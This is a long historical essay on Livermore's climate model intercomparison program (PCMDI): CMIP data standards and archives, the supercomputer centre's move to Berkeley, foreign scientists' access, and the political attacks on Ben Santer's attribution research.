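Public data can still be hard to use. A file labelled "temperature" might give the temperature of the ground or of the air just above it, at one moment or averaged over a month, in Celsius or in kelvin. A researcher with twenty models could spend weeks finding out what each model's files contained.

From CMIP3 onwards, every variable had one short name. Surface temperature is `ts`, the temperature of the air near the surface is `tas`, and rainfall and snowfall together are `pr`. Each file holds a single variable, so someone who wants rainfall doesn't have to download anything else. The files are in netCDF format, which stores a description of the data alongside the numbers. The Climate and Forecast (CF) conventions specify what the description must contain, such as the units, the position of each grid cell and whether a value is an average. Each file also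 lists the institution, the model and the experiment. Because all the files follow the same rules, an analyst can write one program and run it on everybody's results.

This meant extra work for the modelling groups, which had to rewrite their output in a form that some of them didn't know. To help, PCMDI wrote a program called the Climate Model Output Rewriter (CMOR). It comes with tables that list the requirements for each variable, and it writes files that meet them. Modellers now speak of "CMORizing" data even when they use another program.

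The last piece was agreed lists of terms for models, institutions and experiments. In CMIP5, different parts of the system kept their own copies of these lists, and the copies became inconsistent. For CMIP6, the organisers put one public version online and had every service use it.

These terms also determine where a file is stored. A CMIP6 directory path looks like this, with an example date at the end:

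`CMIP6/CMIP/E3SM-Project/E3SM-1-0/historical/r1i1p1f1/Amon/tas/gr/v20190913`

| Part of the path | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `CMIP6` | The phase of the project |
| `CMIP` | The set of experiments this one belongs to, here the core |
| `E3SM-Project` | The institution that ran the model |
| `E3SM-1-0` | The model and its version, here the Department of Energy's own |
| `historical` | The experiment |
| `r1i1p1f1` | The particular run: repetition 1, starting method 1, version 1 of the physics, version 1 of the inputs |
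| `Amon` | Monthly data for the atmosphere |
| `tas` | Air temperature near the surface |
| `gr` | Data converted to a different grid from the one the model used |
| `v20190913` | The version of the data, by date |

A researcher can get the same quantity from a competing model by changing the institution and model labels, and the run and grid labels if they differ, then looking up the current version. The version date also lets readers of an older paper tell which files the paper used, even if a group later corrects its data.

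### From registered projects to open licences

In AMIP and the first two phases of CMIP, researchers had to register a subproject to get the data. This was more open than anything before it, but the organisers still knew who was using the data and for what. CMIP3 began with registered projects and later moved to open access, and CMIP5 was open from the start. CMIP6 data carry standard public licences that let anyone reuse them, though some require crediting the source.

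Climate data from American laboratories was hard to get even with permission. In *The Earth System Grid*, Bernholdt, Bharathi and colleagues (2007) describe how access worked before their project, a network funded by the Department of Energy, put the data on the web. Users had to contact the data managers personally, get accounts on their computers and learn how each storage system worked. In practice, only specialists managed to do this.

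The network had its first public release in spring 2004 and was soon distributing CMIP3 data. Users had to register. Bernholdt and colleagues explain that the research sponsors required a record of access by outsiders with no existing relationship to the project, but that the form was short and most of the process was automatic. CMIP3 users could also download files directly from PCMDI without identifying themselves.

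CMIP3, with more than 1,200 users and over 300 journal articles, is the best evidence that people wanted this. Potter and colleagues put the archive at 31 terabytes, and Durack and colleagues put it at 39. Both could be right, since the archive kept growing after the IPCC's 2007 report and the larger figure describes it at the end of the phase in 2009. By then users had downloaded 470 terabytes, about twelve times the archive's size.

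Open data led to a new complaint from the modelling groups, who wanted credit when other people published papers based on their simulations. This was their main request after CMIP5. Durack and colleagues describe the service created in response, which gives each CMIP6 dataset a permanent identifier, like those of journal articles, so that researchers can cite it. By the time Durack and colleagues wrote, the datasets had been cited more than 6,700 times.

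### From one server to a federation

The whole CMIP3 archive was stored on a single system at Livermore, and occasional hardware failures made it unavailable. CMIP5 was going to be almost forty times as large. In December 2008 PCMDI signed an agreement with British and German data centres to build what became the Earth System Grid Federation.

In the federation, a modelling group publishes its output on whichever server, or node, is most convenient. Because every node uses the same terms to describe its data, a researcher can search for a dataset without knowing where it is. The main nodes copy files from one another, and the researcher downloads whichever copy is easiest to reach. At CMIP5's peak, 30 nodes were publishing its data. Including copies, the CMIP6 data total 27.5 petabytes.

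The system was fragile. Its leaders expected no money specifically for running it as a reliable service, although thousands of people might depend on it. Before CMIP6 data arrived in 2018, a team drawn from the nodes ran five rehearsals with increasing amounts of data to make sure that sites that hadn't written the software could operate it. Finding and downloading large amounts of data was also awkward enough for users that France's Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote a separate program to do it.

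### What outside checking found

During CMIP3, reports from outside users led to the withdrawal of all of one modelling centre's simulations, because its model had a significant bug. The centre's staff had presumably checked their results before submitting them. Without public data, the faulty simulations might have stayed in the literature for years.

For CMIP3 and CMIP5, users emailed problems to PCMDI, which kept a public list and told the centre concerned. CMIP6 had a more formal service, which had recorded more than 460 problems by the time Durack and colleagues wrote. The groups responsible had resolved over half of them. But reporting is voluntary, and fewer than a quarter of the groups used the service. The number of withdrawn datasets suggests that many errors went unreported.

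The bigger gap is in the documentation of the models themselves. Output shows what a model did, but explaining why usually requires knowing how its developers built it. PCMDI published descriptions of the models for the first AMIP. A much more ambitious European system for collecting them in CMIP5 arrived late and was hard to use, so its maintainers entered much of the information themselves after the phase ended. Its replacement for CMIP6 was also late. Researchers who want to link differences in results to differences in design have had to piece together incomplete public information or guess from the results. This is a serious weakness, since Cess started by asking why the models disagreed.

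### How much of this PCMDI caused

PCMDI didn't invent the common experiment, since Cess's comparison came first. WCRP's committees decided what AMIP and CMIP would test. The modelling groups ran the simulations, and from CMIP3 onwards they also did most of the tedious work of rewriting the results.

The technical standards came from several groups. An American university consortium developed netCDF. The CF conventions merged two earlier sets of rules, one from the National Center for Atmospheric Research and one by Jonathan Gregory, Bob Drach and Simon Tett, of whom only Drach worked at Livermore. CMIP3 then required all participants to follow the conventions, and PCMDI's software made it practical to comply.

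Scientific custom was changing at the same time. Researchers had become interested in sharing model output by the early 1990s, and the internet made it much easier. By about 2000 other American laboratories were sharing climate data, and a German centre had already begun archiving model results for the IPCC. The IPCC's reports also gave groups a further reason to take part in CMIP by making it much more visible. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project* (2020), a history of CMIP, finds that the project's design evolved closely with the needs of those reports, which has drawn some criticism.

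PCMDI's clearest contribution was to run the shared archive through the 1990s and early 2000s. Its permanent staff converted other people's files and answered their questions. Universities seldom pay people to do that, and a modelling centre would have had to spend its own budget on its rivals' data. Some shared archive would probably have appeared anyway, given the work under way in Germany and at other American laboratories, but perhaps several years later and with less consistent data.

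Livermore's share of the work has since shrunk. A British centre led the preparation of the list of variables for CMIP6, a job the CMIP Panel and PCMDI had previously coordinated. The citation service is German, the service for reporting errors is French, and an Italian centre counts the downloads. Most of this account relies on a paper by Durack and colleagues. Its lead author worked at PCMDI, but about two thirds of its authors worked elsewhere, and several of those built the European services, so they had little reason to overstate Livermore's role.

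## Whether the weapons laboratory's rules limited foreign scientists, computing and publication

Mello and Weida expected secrecy to hinder civilian research at a weapons laboratory. PCMDI's public archive doesn't prove them wrong, because a laboratory can release data and still turn away visitors, restrict access to its computers or delay its scientists' papers.

Livermore's security did not stop foreign groups from joining AMIP, at least in the early 1990s. Modellers from Moscow, St Petersburg and Beijing took part, and PCMDI offered to bring someone from each group to Livermore to use the supercomputers there. There is much less evidence about later visitors or how the laboratory reviewed papers.

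### A separate computing centre

The supercomputers belonged to an unclassified government centre that opened at Livermore in 1974, originally for research on nuclear fusion. It is now called the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC).

The centre started out alongside the weapons work, sharing a machine room in the laboratory's classified area, according to *Kirby Fong Recalls the Early Years at NERSC* (Fong, 2014). Fong, who joined in 1976, writes that the centre later got its own building in an unclassified area, where users could visit. The staff put stickers on their data tapes to tell them apart from those of the laboratory's main computer centre.

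For several years the centre paid for one high school student from each state to spend two weeks there, and Edward Teller gave a talk to one group. A visiting climate scientist could presumably get into the building too, though a foreigner may have faced more checks than an American student.

The centre began giving some of its computer time to other subjects in 1983. By 1987, about 14% went to health and environmental research, according to Berkeley Lab. When Gates set up PCMDI in 1989, the laboratory already had a large unclassified machine room that served outsiders, so the program didn't have to negotiate an exception to the rules for weapons computers.

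*ERSUG Meeting Minutes* (Fong, Stevens and Kendall, 1996) records a discussion among users in January 1996. One of them, Bruce Cohen, said the centre's lack of integration with Livermore had reassured people that it was a national facility and did not favour its host.

Access to unclassified systems was still guarded. At the same meeting Maureen McCarthy said that Pacific Northwest Laboratory, another Department of Energy laboratory, would want to know whom NERSC was letting in before the two linked their file systems. This was an ordinary computer security worry that would have come up wherever the centre was.

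### Foreign groups on Livermore's machines

An AMIP simulation covered ten years, which was more than many groups could run without the free computer time and visits that Gates described in 1992. Groups that ran their models at Livermore also didn't have to ship their results, because they stored the output on the same system.

Phillips (1994) writes in *A Summary Documentation of the AMIP Models* that the Department of Energy's funding for computer time allowed many groups to take part that would otherwise have lacked the resources. He lists 30 groups, 16 of them outside the United States. Most ran their models elsewhere, but twelve ran them at Livermore, and AMIP would have been considerably smaller without them.

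According to PCMDI, the model from the Department of Numerical Mathematics in Moscow needed about three minutes on a Cray 2 supercomputer to simulate one day. AMIP covered 3,653 days, so the full run would have taken about 183 hours, or more than a week of continuous computing.

PCMDI's description of the run doesn't give the machine's location. But Livermore's centre had two Cray-2s, and a Moscow institute is unlikely to have owned one because the United States had long restricted supercomputer exports to the Soviet Union. If the run took place at Livermore, scientists from Moscow were using a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory within a few years of the end of the Cold War. As recently as the mid-1980s, American officials had worried about foreign nationals getting access to such machines and running harmful programs.

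### Why the computers moved to Berkeley

In 1996 the computing centre moved from Livermore to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which does unclassified research beside a university campus. The available evidence suggests that the move had more to do with money and a wish to put the computers near other civilian scientists than with the inconvenience of Livermore's security.

GAO's *Relocation of Energy's Supercomputer* (1995), a review by Congress's auditors, explains how the Department of Energy made the decision. Early in fiscal year 1995, the department's Energy Research Program informally asked Berkeley's director whether moving the centre there would save money. In April it asked both laboratories for proposals to run the centre on 15 to 20 percent less funding. Two panels with outside experts evaluated successive versions of the proposals, and the program announced in November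 that Berkeley had won.

The proposals had to address six criteria:

- benefits to the Energy Research Program
- cost savings
- the effect on the program's missions of collaboration inside and outside the laboratory
- commitment from the laboratory's management
- the technical approach
- the ability to take up future technology

None of the six criteria mentions security or foreign users. "Collaboration outside the laboratory" could include easier access for visitors, so the panels may have considered access. GAO reviewed only the costs, not how the panels judged the other criteria.

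Cost doesn't explain the choice between the two laboratories very well either. Livermore proposed to run the centre for about $37.8 million a year and Berkeley for $38.4 million. Berkeley also expected to spend $4.4 million on the move, though its proposal included about ten more staff, partly because it could hire nine graduate students. A department official told the auditors that the move should improve the centre's technical performance.

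Bill McCurdy, who ran the centre at Livermore, told users in 1995 that the reassessment was "entirely a Headquarters decision". His message, in NERSC's *Why the June 1995 ERSUG Meeting is Important*, focuses on the budget cut and the balance between good service and new technology, and does not complain about security. He was then leading Livermore's bid, so he had little reason to mention the laboratory's drawbacks. Berkeley later hired him to run its computing.

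Berkeley made its own case for the centre on scientific grounds. In *New High Performance Computing Center established at Berkeley Lab* (Kahn, 1995), the laboratory's director, Charles Shank, talks of integrating computing with research across the laboratory. Kahn adds that the laboratory was conveniently located between the university campus and a mathematics institute. At the January 1996 meeting, Berkeley's deputy director argued that having so many of the department's civilian scientists nearby would bring the centre into closer contact with typical users.

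The computing centre's move left PCMDI in a laboratory with a much smaller civilian science budget. Defence programs paid for most of Livermore, but in fiscal year 1995 the laboratory also had $118 million from the Energy Research Program, the part of the department that funded PCMDI. The computing centre accounted for $56 million of this.

### What PCMDI lost and kept

According to *State of NERSC Address* (Simon and Kramer, 1997), the largest supercomputer and the data storage moved in May 1996, and the centre switched off the Cray-2s in August. Fortunately, AMIP's first round of simulations was over by then. PCMDI's *AMIP Newsletter* (April 1996) reported that the complete monthly data had been available to the analysis teams for a year, and that the second round should start in July.

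PCMDI could no longer invite a foreign modeller to Livermore and give them time on a nearby supercomputer. Its plans for the second round instead offered groups a quick check of their results and an evaluation soon after they sent in their data. This would have been useful to a group with its own supercomputer, but not much help to one that couldn't run a 17-year simulation. If the move did harm participation, it probably affected the poorer groups most.

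The program kept its staff, archive and file server when NERSC moved to Berkeley in 1996. It also kept some connection with the centre. Durack and colleagues report that NERSC held copies of data from several climate projects at Berkeley and later became one of the nodes of the Earth System Grid Federation. PCMDI's most influential work, on CMIP3 and the data standards, came after the move. The supercomputers had helped to launch the program, but it evidently did not need them nearby to continue.

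### Foreign scientists at Livermore

An international comparison needs foreign modelling groups to take part, but their members don't necessarily have to enter the laboratory. The evidence that these groups took part is excellent. Phillips describes the 30 groups as representing most of the world's global modelling centres. If the laboratory's reputation or rules had put off many groups, some important centres would probably have been missing.

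Foreign scientists also had influence over AMIP. In 1996 a PCMDI scientist chaired its seven-member advisory panel, but four of the other members worked in Melbourne, Paris, Reading and Victoria, British Columbia. The panel helped design the second round and decided which outside teams could have the most detailed data.

The evidence on whether foreign scientists could enter the laboratory is weaker. Gates's offer of visits shows that PCMDI expected foreign modellers to be able to come, and twelve groups used the machines, which suggests that many did. Neither fact shows how long they waited for approval, whether they needed escorts, or whether the laboratory treated Russians differently from Canadians. A group could also have taken part in the comparison even if one of its members had failed to get in.

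AMIP held its first international conference in May 1995 in Monterey, a coastal city south of San Francisco, rather than at Livermore. More than 150 people attended, and nearly every modelling group gave a report. Meeting there avoided bringing a large foreign audience into a weapons laboratory, but Monterey was also a reasonable choice because one of the modelling groups, from the Naval Research Laboratory, was based there. PCMDI's newsletter gives no reason for the location, so the choice is at most weak evidence that the laboratory's rules kept the conference away.

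The bigger limitation is that AMIP's visitors came in the early 1990s, an unusually good time for scientific cooperation between the United States and Russia. Their experience is poor evidence of how Livermore would receive a Russian or Chinese climate scientist today.

It is also poor evidence about jobs. Permanent staff need access every day for years, rather than the few weeks a visitor needs to run one model, and they have more to lose if the rules change. PCMDI depended on long-serving staff to maintain the archive and the standards, so rules on employment could have harmed it more than rules on visits. A foreign scientist who saw the laboratory's name on a job advertisement and never applied would not appear in the program's records.

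### Whether remote access made up for limits on entry

Perhaps an international program could work inside a weapons laboratory because hardly any participants had to go there. If groups could send in their results and download everyone else's, limits on entry to the site would do little harm.

This explanation fits CMIP3 and the later phases well, since by then researchers abroad could get the data over the internet. Some of the data had been available outside the United States earlier. The IPCC set up a data distribution centre in September 1997, and the German Climate Computing Centre took charge of archiving AMIP and CMIP results for it.

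It fits AMIP's first round much less well. Twelve groups depended on Livermore's supercomputers, and PCMDI supported visits by the people who would use them. Other groups mostly sent their data on hard drives.

Networks were improving quickly, though. Berkeley Lab recalled that the computing centre's early users received data at 110 bits per second, whereas around the centre's twenty-fifth anniversary, when the lab was writing, the network could carry up to 155 million. Sending the roughly one gigabyte of data from AMIP's first round would have taken more than two years at the old speed and less than a minute at the new one.

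PCMDI admitted in the 1996 newsletter that some participants abroad still found the web too slow to be practical, and offered to supply its documentation for them to host on their own sites. Slow connections were a more obvious obstacle for those groups than the laboratory's security.

PCMDI had good reasons unrelated to security for developing remote access. Its users were on several continents, and the data eventually became too much for one site. Remote access probably reduced the damage that entry rules could do, but mostly as a side effect. It would have helped much less in 1989, when the program was trying to win over groups that couldn't afford the experiment.

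Some scientific work is also hard to do from a distance. In *New supercomputing center will have major impact on Lab science* (Kahn 1995), McCurdy pointed out that Berkeley's scientists had always been able to reach the Livermore machines through the network, but said the move would give them routine direct contact with the staff. Direct contact presumably helped at PCMDI too. A modeller in Beijing could download the files, but might have learned more about why the models disagreed by spending a month working alongside the staff.

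### Papers and release numbers

Livermore's scientists must release their work through the laboratory's document system, and its reference numbers appear on PCMDI's publications. Phillips's guide to the AMIP models is UCRL-ID-116384, and the Department of Energy's catalogue lists a revised version of Gates's AMIP paper as UCRL-ID-111532-Rev.1. Even the web copy of the 1996 newsletter has a number. UCRL stands for University of California Radiation Laboratory, Livermore's original name.

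A release number shows that the laboratory approved a document for release, but not how long approval took or whether a reviewer asked for changes.

The printed notices are not a reliable guide to practice either. The notice in Phillips's report describes it as "intended primarily for internal or limited external distribution", yet the same page lists where the public can buy a copy. The notice also includes a statement that the author's opinions may or may not be those of the laboratory. This looks like standard legal wording, but it could help a climate scientist because it lets the laboratory release a paper without endorsing it.

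How Phillips produced the guide is better evidence. He thanks representatives of the modelling groups for repeatedly correcting errors in earlier drafts. Two of the groups were in Russia and one was in China, so scientists there had probably read parts of a Livermore report before it was published. Phillips revised the guide often after publication. Version 1.2 appeared on the web in August 1995, and version 1.3 was in preparation by the following April. The introduction that PCMDI had online in July 1996 still carried the 1994 release number. If the laboratory was reviewing each revision, the reviews were not causing much delay.

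This was a technical catalogue, however, and unlikely to embarrass anyone. A paper that blamed people for global warming, or said that a government's climate policy was failing, would be a much harder test of the system. The catalogue's approval is little evidence of how the laboratory would treat such a paper.

Livermore's review also covered only a small part of the research that came out of the program. Most of the archive's users worked elsewhere, and a French or Australian team could publish its analysis without asking the laboratory. The World Climate Research Programme published the proceedings of the Monterey conference and mailed them from Geneva. Even if Livermore had delayed all of PCMDI's own papers, outsiders could still have published their findings.

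The restrictions AMIP's users did encounter came largely from the scientists. After the panel approved an analysis project, Gates wrote, PCMDI asked each modelling group whether it was willing to release its data. By April 1996 all the groups had agreed to make their monthly results public, but the six-hourly results were still available only to approved teams. PCMDI gave away working copies of its program for displaying climate data, but a nonprofit institution had to sign a collaboration agreement to get the source code.

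Publications can't settle whether the laboratory ever interfered, because the published literature would look much the same if a laboratory reviewer had blocked an article or persuaded its author to soften a conclusion. Correspondence between PCMDI's scientists and the reviewers would be better evidence, as would interviews with former staff, who no longer need the laboratory's permission to publish.

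## Whether the findings stayed credible under attack

Ben Santer's research was a harder test of the laboratory than Phillips's catalogue of models. Santer joined PCMDI in August 1992 and studied whether people were causing the warming that thermometers had recorded. In 1995 he led the chapter on that question in the IPCC's second report, and critics have attacked the work ever since. By 2025 the attacks included a report from the Department of Energy, which had paid for much of the work.

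### How fingerprint detection works

A rise in the planet's average temperature is weak evidence about its cause, because a brighter sun and extra carbon dioxide would both produce one. Fingerprint detection instead uses the pattern of warming and cooling across places, heights and times. Santer (2010) explains in *Guest commentary from Ben Santer* that each cause should leave a different pattern. Scientists use climate models to predict each pattern.

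*The 1995 IPCC Report* (Edwards and Schneider, 1997) gives the main examples of how different influences on the climate produce different patterns of temperature change. (Stephen Schneider, a climatologist, took part in the IPCC's meetings.) A brighter sun would warm the surface, the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere above it at the same time, whereas greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere. Sulphate particles from burning coal and oil have a cooling effect, mostly by day and in the Northern Hemisphere, and especially in summer.

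A simple score for comparing patterns multiplies the predicted change at each place by the observed change there, then adds up the results. Agreement on the direction of change raises the score, and disagreement lowers it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Height | Predicted for greenhouse gases (°C) | Predicted for a brighter sun (°C) | Observed (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper stratosphere | −2 | +1 | −1.5 |
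| Lower stratosphere | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Lower atmosphere | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |

Greenhouse gases score 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4. The sun scores −1.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −1.5, so it is a poor explanation even though it correctly predicts warming near the ground.

Real studies use far more places and allow for the size of the patterns. They also have to allow for chance. Control runs, which hold sunlight and carbon dioxide constant, show how much temperatures drift without any outside cause. If the real world's score rises over the years to a level that control runs rarely reach, chance is an unlikely explanation.

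The evidence in 1995 was suggestive but far from overwhelming. Models that included only carbon dioxide simulated about 1°C of warming over the previous century, twice the measured amount, and they warmed the Northern Hemisphere too much compared with the Southern. Edwards and Schneider accept that critics such as Patrick Michaels of the University of Virginia rightly pointed this out. When modellers added sulphate particles, the simulated pattern changed, and its match with observations improved over time.

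That match still had roughly a 10 percent chance of being an accident. Part of the stratosphere's cooling came from the loss of ozone, so the cooling alone could not identify the effect of greenhouse gases. Evidence from tree rings, glaciers and ice cores suggested that a natural warming of half a degree in a century happens perhaps once in a thousand years. Schneider estimated an 80 to 90 percent chance that the warming was not natural.

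### A late chapter and a long meeting

At least two scientists declined to lead Chapter 8 of the report before Santer accepted. His team was not complete until April 1994, months after work on the other chapters had started. In the rush, they left the draft with a summary at each end, while every other chapter had only one.

In July 1995 Santer presented the evidence to about six dozen climate scientists in Asheville, North Carolina. Edwards and Schneider guess that a quarter of them knew the subject in depth. The discussion lasted for hours and changed the wording, but most of the conclusions survived. Hundreds more scientists reviewed the next two drafts.

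Delegates from 96 countries then met in Madrid in November. They approved the report's short summary for policymakers word by word but only "accepted" the chapters, which meant trusting the authors to deal properly with reviewers' comments. They argued mostly about Santer's chapter. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted a very weak statement about human influence, or none. The delegate from Kenya proposed dropping the chapter.

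The chair set up a smaller group to revise the text. Schneider recalls that the Kenyan delegate, who had scientific training, sat next to him there and asked about the models and the statistics. The delegate then told the full meeting that he no longer objected. The Saudi delegates stayed away from the group and objected again afterwards.

Before the Madrid meeting, the chapter's main conclusion was, "Taken together, these results point towards a human influence on climate." On the last evening in Madrid, the delegates spent hours looking for the right adjective and settled on, "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

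Physics Today reported in 1996 that Santer went from Madrid to England and spent two days in a hotel room going through comments and revising the chapter. He removed the second summary and worked about half of its material into another part of the chapter. The IPCC accepted the whole report in Rome in December, and nobody reviewed Santer's final text again.

### The charge of "scientific cleansing"

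The Global Climate Coalition, a group of businesses that opposed immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, claimed in May 1996 that Santer had removed the uncertainties from the chapter. It called this "scientific cleansing". The report was not yet on sale in the United States, so many Americans who commented on the claim had not read the chapter.

Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, brought the accusation to a much bigger audience in the Wall Street Journal with *A Major Deception on Global Warming* (1996). He argued that scientists and governments had accepted one version of the chapter and the IPCC had published another. The sentences he quoted as missing were cautions about how hard it was to attribute warming to people. He called this the most disturbing "corruption of the peer-review process" he had seen. *Hot Politics*, from the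 Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market campaign group, makes the same complaint, that reviewers had not approved the changes.

The timing mattered because a United Nations climate conference was about to meet in Geneva. On 17 July, the US government announced there that it would support binding limits on emissions, and its representative quoted the IPCC report at length.

Santer and about 40 other scientists replied to the newspaper. The American Meteorological Society and UCAR's *An open letter to Ben Santer* (1996) reprints their reply in full. They said that IPCC rules required authors to respond to comments, including those made in Madrid. About a fifth of the chapter still dealt with uncertainties, and its main conclusion was the same as in the October draft. The IPCC's chairman and two colleagues wrote in their own letter that the US government had asked for the chapters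 to stay open until after the Madrid discussions. The newspaper left out the names of Santer's co-signers and more than half of the IPCC letter.

The reply is convincing on the science. "Suggests" is no stronger than "point towards", and the summary for policymakers included a frank sentence about the limits of the evidence. "Discernible" is slightly stronger, but governments chose it in an open meeting.

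The procedure is harder to defend. Edwards and Schneider sided with Santer, and Schneider signed the letter, but they found that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after a chapter had been accepted. They admitted that Seitz's reading was "not... completely implausible", though they thought he was using it to distract people from the evidence. Nature's editors at the time called the industry group's analysis politically motivated and generally false, but they also thought the changes might have produced a subtle shift towards the report's conclusions.

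Santer seems to have done what the IPCC asked of him, but the IPCC was careless to let one author make the last changes to its most disputed chapter without a final check. PCMDI's open archive did not help in this dispute, which was about who may edit a text and when.

Public evidence, including the archive, mattered more for the charges about the science. S. Fred Singer, who ran a group critical of mainstream climate science, claimed that the conclusion depended on two of Santer's own papers. The chapter cites more than 130 papers, and about half a dozen research groups had found a human fingerprint. Santer had published one of the two papers in Nature with Karl Taylor of PCMDI and others. Michaels argued that it used a convenient stretch of the temperature record and that the result would disappear over a longer one. Santer's team repeated the analysis over the longer record and reported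 in December 1996 that the fingerprint became clearer.

That is how a scientific dispute is supposed to go, but answering the accusations took most of Santer's summer, and he told Edwards and Schneider that it kept him from his research. According to Santer, Michaels was still repeating the criticism in 2010 without mentioning the reply.

### Who stood up for Santer

Most of Santer's public support came from outside Livermore. Apart from Santer, only Karl Taylor signed the letter as a Livermore employee, and more than half of the co-signers worked outside the United States. They were hardly neutral, since they had all worked on the same report as Santer. The American Meteorological Society and the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research, a consortium of universities, had less of a personal stake. Their leaders wrote that Seitz had gone beyond disagreeing with the science and attacked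 Santer's honesty.

Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican congressman from California, wrote to the Department of Energy to ask where Santer's funding came from and who had authorised him to work on the IPCC report. *Perspectives of Scientists Who Become Targets*, a profile by the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund, reports that the inquiry found no misconduct.

It is less clear what Livermore's managers and the department did that summer. They may have defended Santer privately or waited for the story to pass. The attacks over the IPCC report evidently did not ruin his career at the laboratory. He kept his job, and PCMDI lists two later honours from the department, its E.O. Lawrence Award in 2002 and a fellowship in 2005 from the program that funds PCMDI. Both came under a Republican president.

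### The request for Santer's data

In 2007 David Douglass and colleagues, including Singer, reported that climate models disagreed with measurements of warming in the tropical atmosphere. Santer thought their statistical test was faulty. He and his colleagues tried it on random numbers with known properties to check whether it would show differences that weren't there. In 2008 they published a paper finding the models and observations consistent.

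Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian who checks the statistics in climate papers, wanted to check this one. Satellites pick up microwaves from a thick layer of air rather than measuring the temperature at a single height, so Santer's team had used each model's output to calculate what a satellite would have recorded. PCMDI's archive held the output but not the results of this calculation. McIntyre asked Santer for those results, a file of perhaps two megabytes, and published the exchange in *Santer Refuses Data Request* (McIntyre, 2008). Santer replied, "I see no reason why I should do your work for you," and asked him not to write again.

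Santer argued that handing over his intermediate results would defeat the purpose of an audit, in a November 2008 email posted on RealClimate (2008), a blog run by climate scientists. The model output, the observations and the methods for turning one into the other were all public. Douglass's team had already done the same calculation and got almost identical average trends.

McIntyre replied that he was interested in the statistics, not in collecting and converting the data. This was also reasonable, because if he had redone everything and got a different answer, he would not have known whether the conversion or the statistical test was responsible. Repeating a study from the beginning is a more independent check, but starting from the study's own numbers makes a particular mistake easier to find, and Santer could have sent the file in a few minutes.

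McIntyre then used the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. He first tried the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, where four of Santer's co-authors worked. Climate Audit's *Santer and the 4 NOAA Coauthors* quotes replies in which they say they had no such files. McIntyre also sent a request about tropical air temperatures to the Department of Energy. According to Climate Audit's *Submitted Article on Tropical Troposphere Trends* (2009), the reply came from NNSA, the agency within the department that looks after the nuclear stockpile, in a letter dated 10 December that put him in a queue.

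PCMDI put the data online on 14 January 2009, along with some that McIntyre had not requested. Climate Audit's *Santer's Boss Seeks to "Clarify Mis-Impressions"* (2009) reproduces a message to McIntyre from David Bader, then PCMDI's director, who said that the release was voluntary and that his staff had begun preparing the files before he heard of the request in December. McIntyre asked why, in that case, Santer had not told him the data were coming. He also pointed out that the files unpacked into a folder called "FOIA", the abbreviation for the Freedom of Information Act.

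Both accounts could be true. The staff may have started work after McIntyre's first email in October and before the formal request reached Bader. Bader also wrote that he had asked the laboratory's information officers whether 15 January would be an acceptable deadline, so the request probably sped up the release even if it didn't cause it.

The weapons laboratory's procedures accounted for some of the delay. Bader told McIntyre that review at Livermore usually added two to four weeks between finishing a manuscript and submitting it to a journal. That wait is inconvenient but hardly censorship, and Santer's refusal caused the longest delay.

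McIntyre, who had no connection to PCMDI, was able to redo part of the paper's analysis and dispute the result without the file. He reproduced one of its tables and claimed that adding temperatures up to 2006, 2007 or 2008 reversed one of its conclusions. He and the economist Ross McKitrick submitted an article about this on 26 January, the day before McIntyre learned that the data were online.

But the refusal made an unusually open program look secretive. *Submission to “Climate Change E-Mails Review”* (Santer, 2010) calls the requests frivolous and says that after McIntyre wrote about them, Santer received threatening emails and his superiors at Livermore and the Department of Energy received complaints.

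### When the criticism came from the Department of Energy

Scott Pruitt, Donald Trump's nominee to run the Environmental Protection Agency, told the Senate that there had been no significant warming since 1998. That year was exceptionally hot because of natural warming in the Pacific, so starting there makes later warming look smaller. Santer and his Livermore colleagues checked the claim against satellite data and found it wrong in a 2017 paper.

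Carbon Brief's January 2026 interview, *Prof Ben Santer*, gives Santer's account of the consequences. The Department of Energy complained to the laboratory's director, who called Santer in and told him the administration could cut his funding and Livermore's. The administration later cut the funding for his group's fingerprint research, and Santer considers that cut a direct result of the paper.

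This is only Santer's recollection, and the department may have had other reasons for the cut. Still, the laboratory allowed the paper to be published even though it contradicted a member of the incoming administration on a politically sensitive subject, which is good evidence of scientific freedom at Livermore. If Santer remembers the director's warning correctly, it shows that using that freedom could have bad consequences.

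In July 2025 the department published its own review of climate science, written by five authors whom Santer describes as noted sceptics, including the physicist Steven Koonin. According to Santer, a section on the stratosphere cited his team's 2023 paper as having found no human fingerprint. He says the paper reported the most convincing fingerprint yet. The lower atmosphere had warmed and the upper atmosphere had cooled, and the signal was especially clear in the upper stratosphere.

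The review came out the day the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it intended to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. Santer believes the department misrepresented his research to support the repeal. He says Koonin argues that governments should not base policy on the IPCC's assessments because the science behind them isn't credible. A group led by the climate scientist Andrew Dessler published a long list of errors in the review, and a study by the National Academies reaffirmed that people are changing the climate.

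Anyone who reads the 2023 paper can easily check whether Santer or the department described it correctly, but most people who hear about a government report will never look up the papers it cites. Santer was semi-retired and about to move to Britain when he spoke to Carbon Brief. Scientists still working at Livermore who said the same would have been publicly contradicting the department that owns their laboratory.

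### Whether anyone blamed the weapons laboratory

None of these critics seems to have argued that the work was untrustworthy because it came from a weapons laboratory. Seitz, Singer and Michaels wrote about editing, data and politics. McIntyre mentioned the nuclear agency only to explain who had sent him a letter. Rohrabacher came closest when he asked who was paying Santer, but he could have asked a scientist at any federal laboratory the same question. Others may have made the argument, but it was not central to the main disputes.

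One likely reason is that the critics were business groups and conservative politicians, who rarely think worse of people for working at a nuclear weapons laboratory. People who do distrust the weapons laboratories, such as disarmament campaigners, had little reason to attack research on global warming.

The host laboratory might matter much more on a subject like nuclear winter, where the weapons laboratories have an obvious interest in the answer. Livermore had no comparable interest in whether carbon dioxide was warming the planet.

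### Who writes the scenarios

Other critics have criticized CMIP itself. To project future climate, a model needs a scenario, which is a set of assumptions about how much carbon dioxide and other pollution people will emit. PCMDI distributes simulations based on these scenarios but doesn't write the scenarios. The IPCC produced a set of 40 in 2000, and teams that model economies and energy use have written them since.

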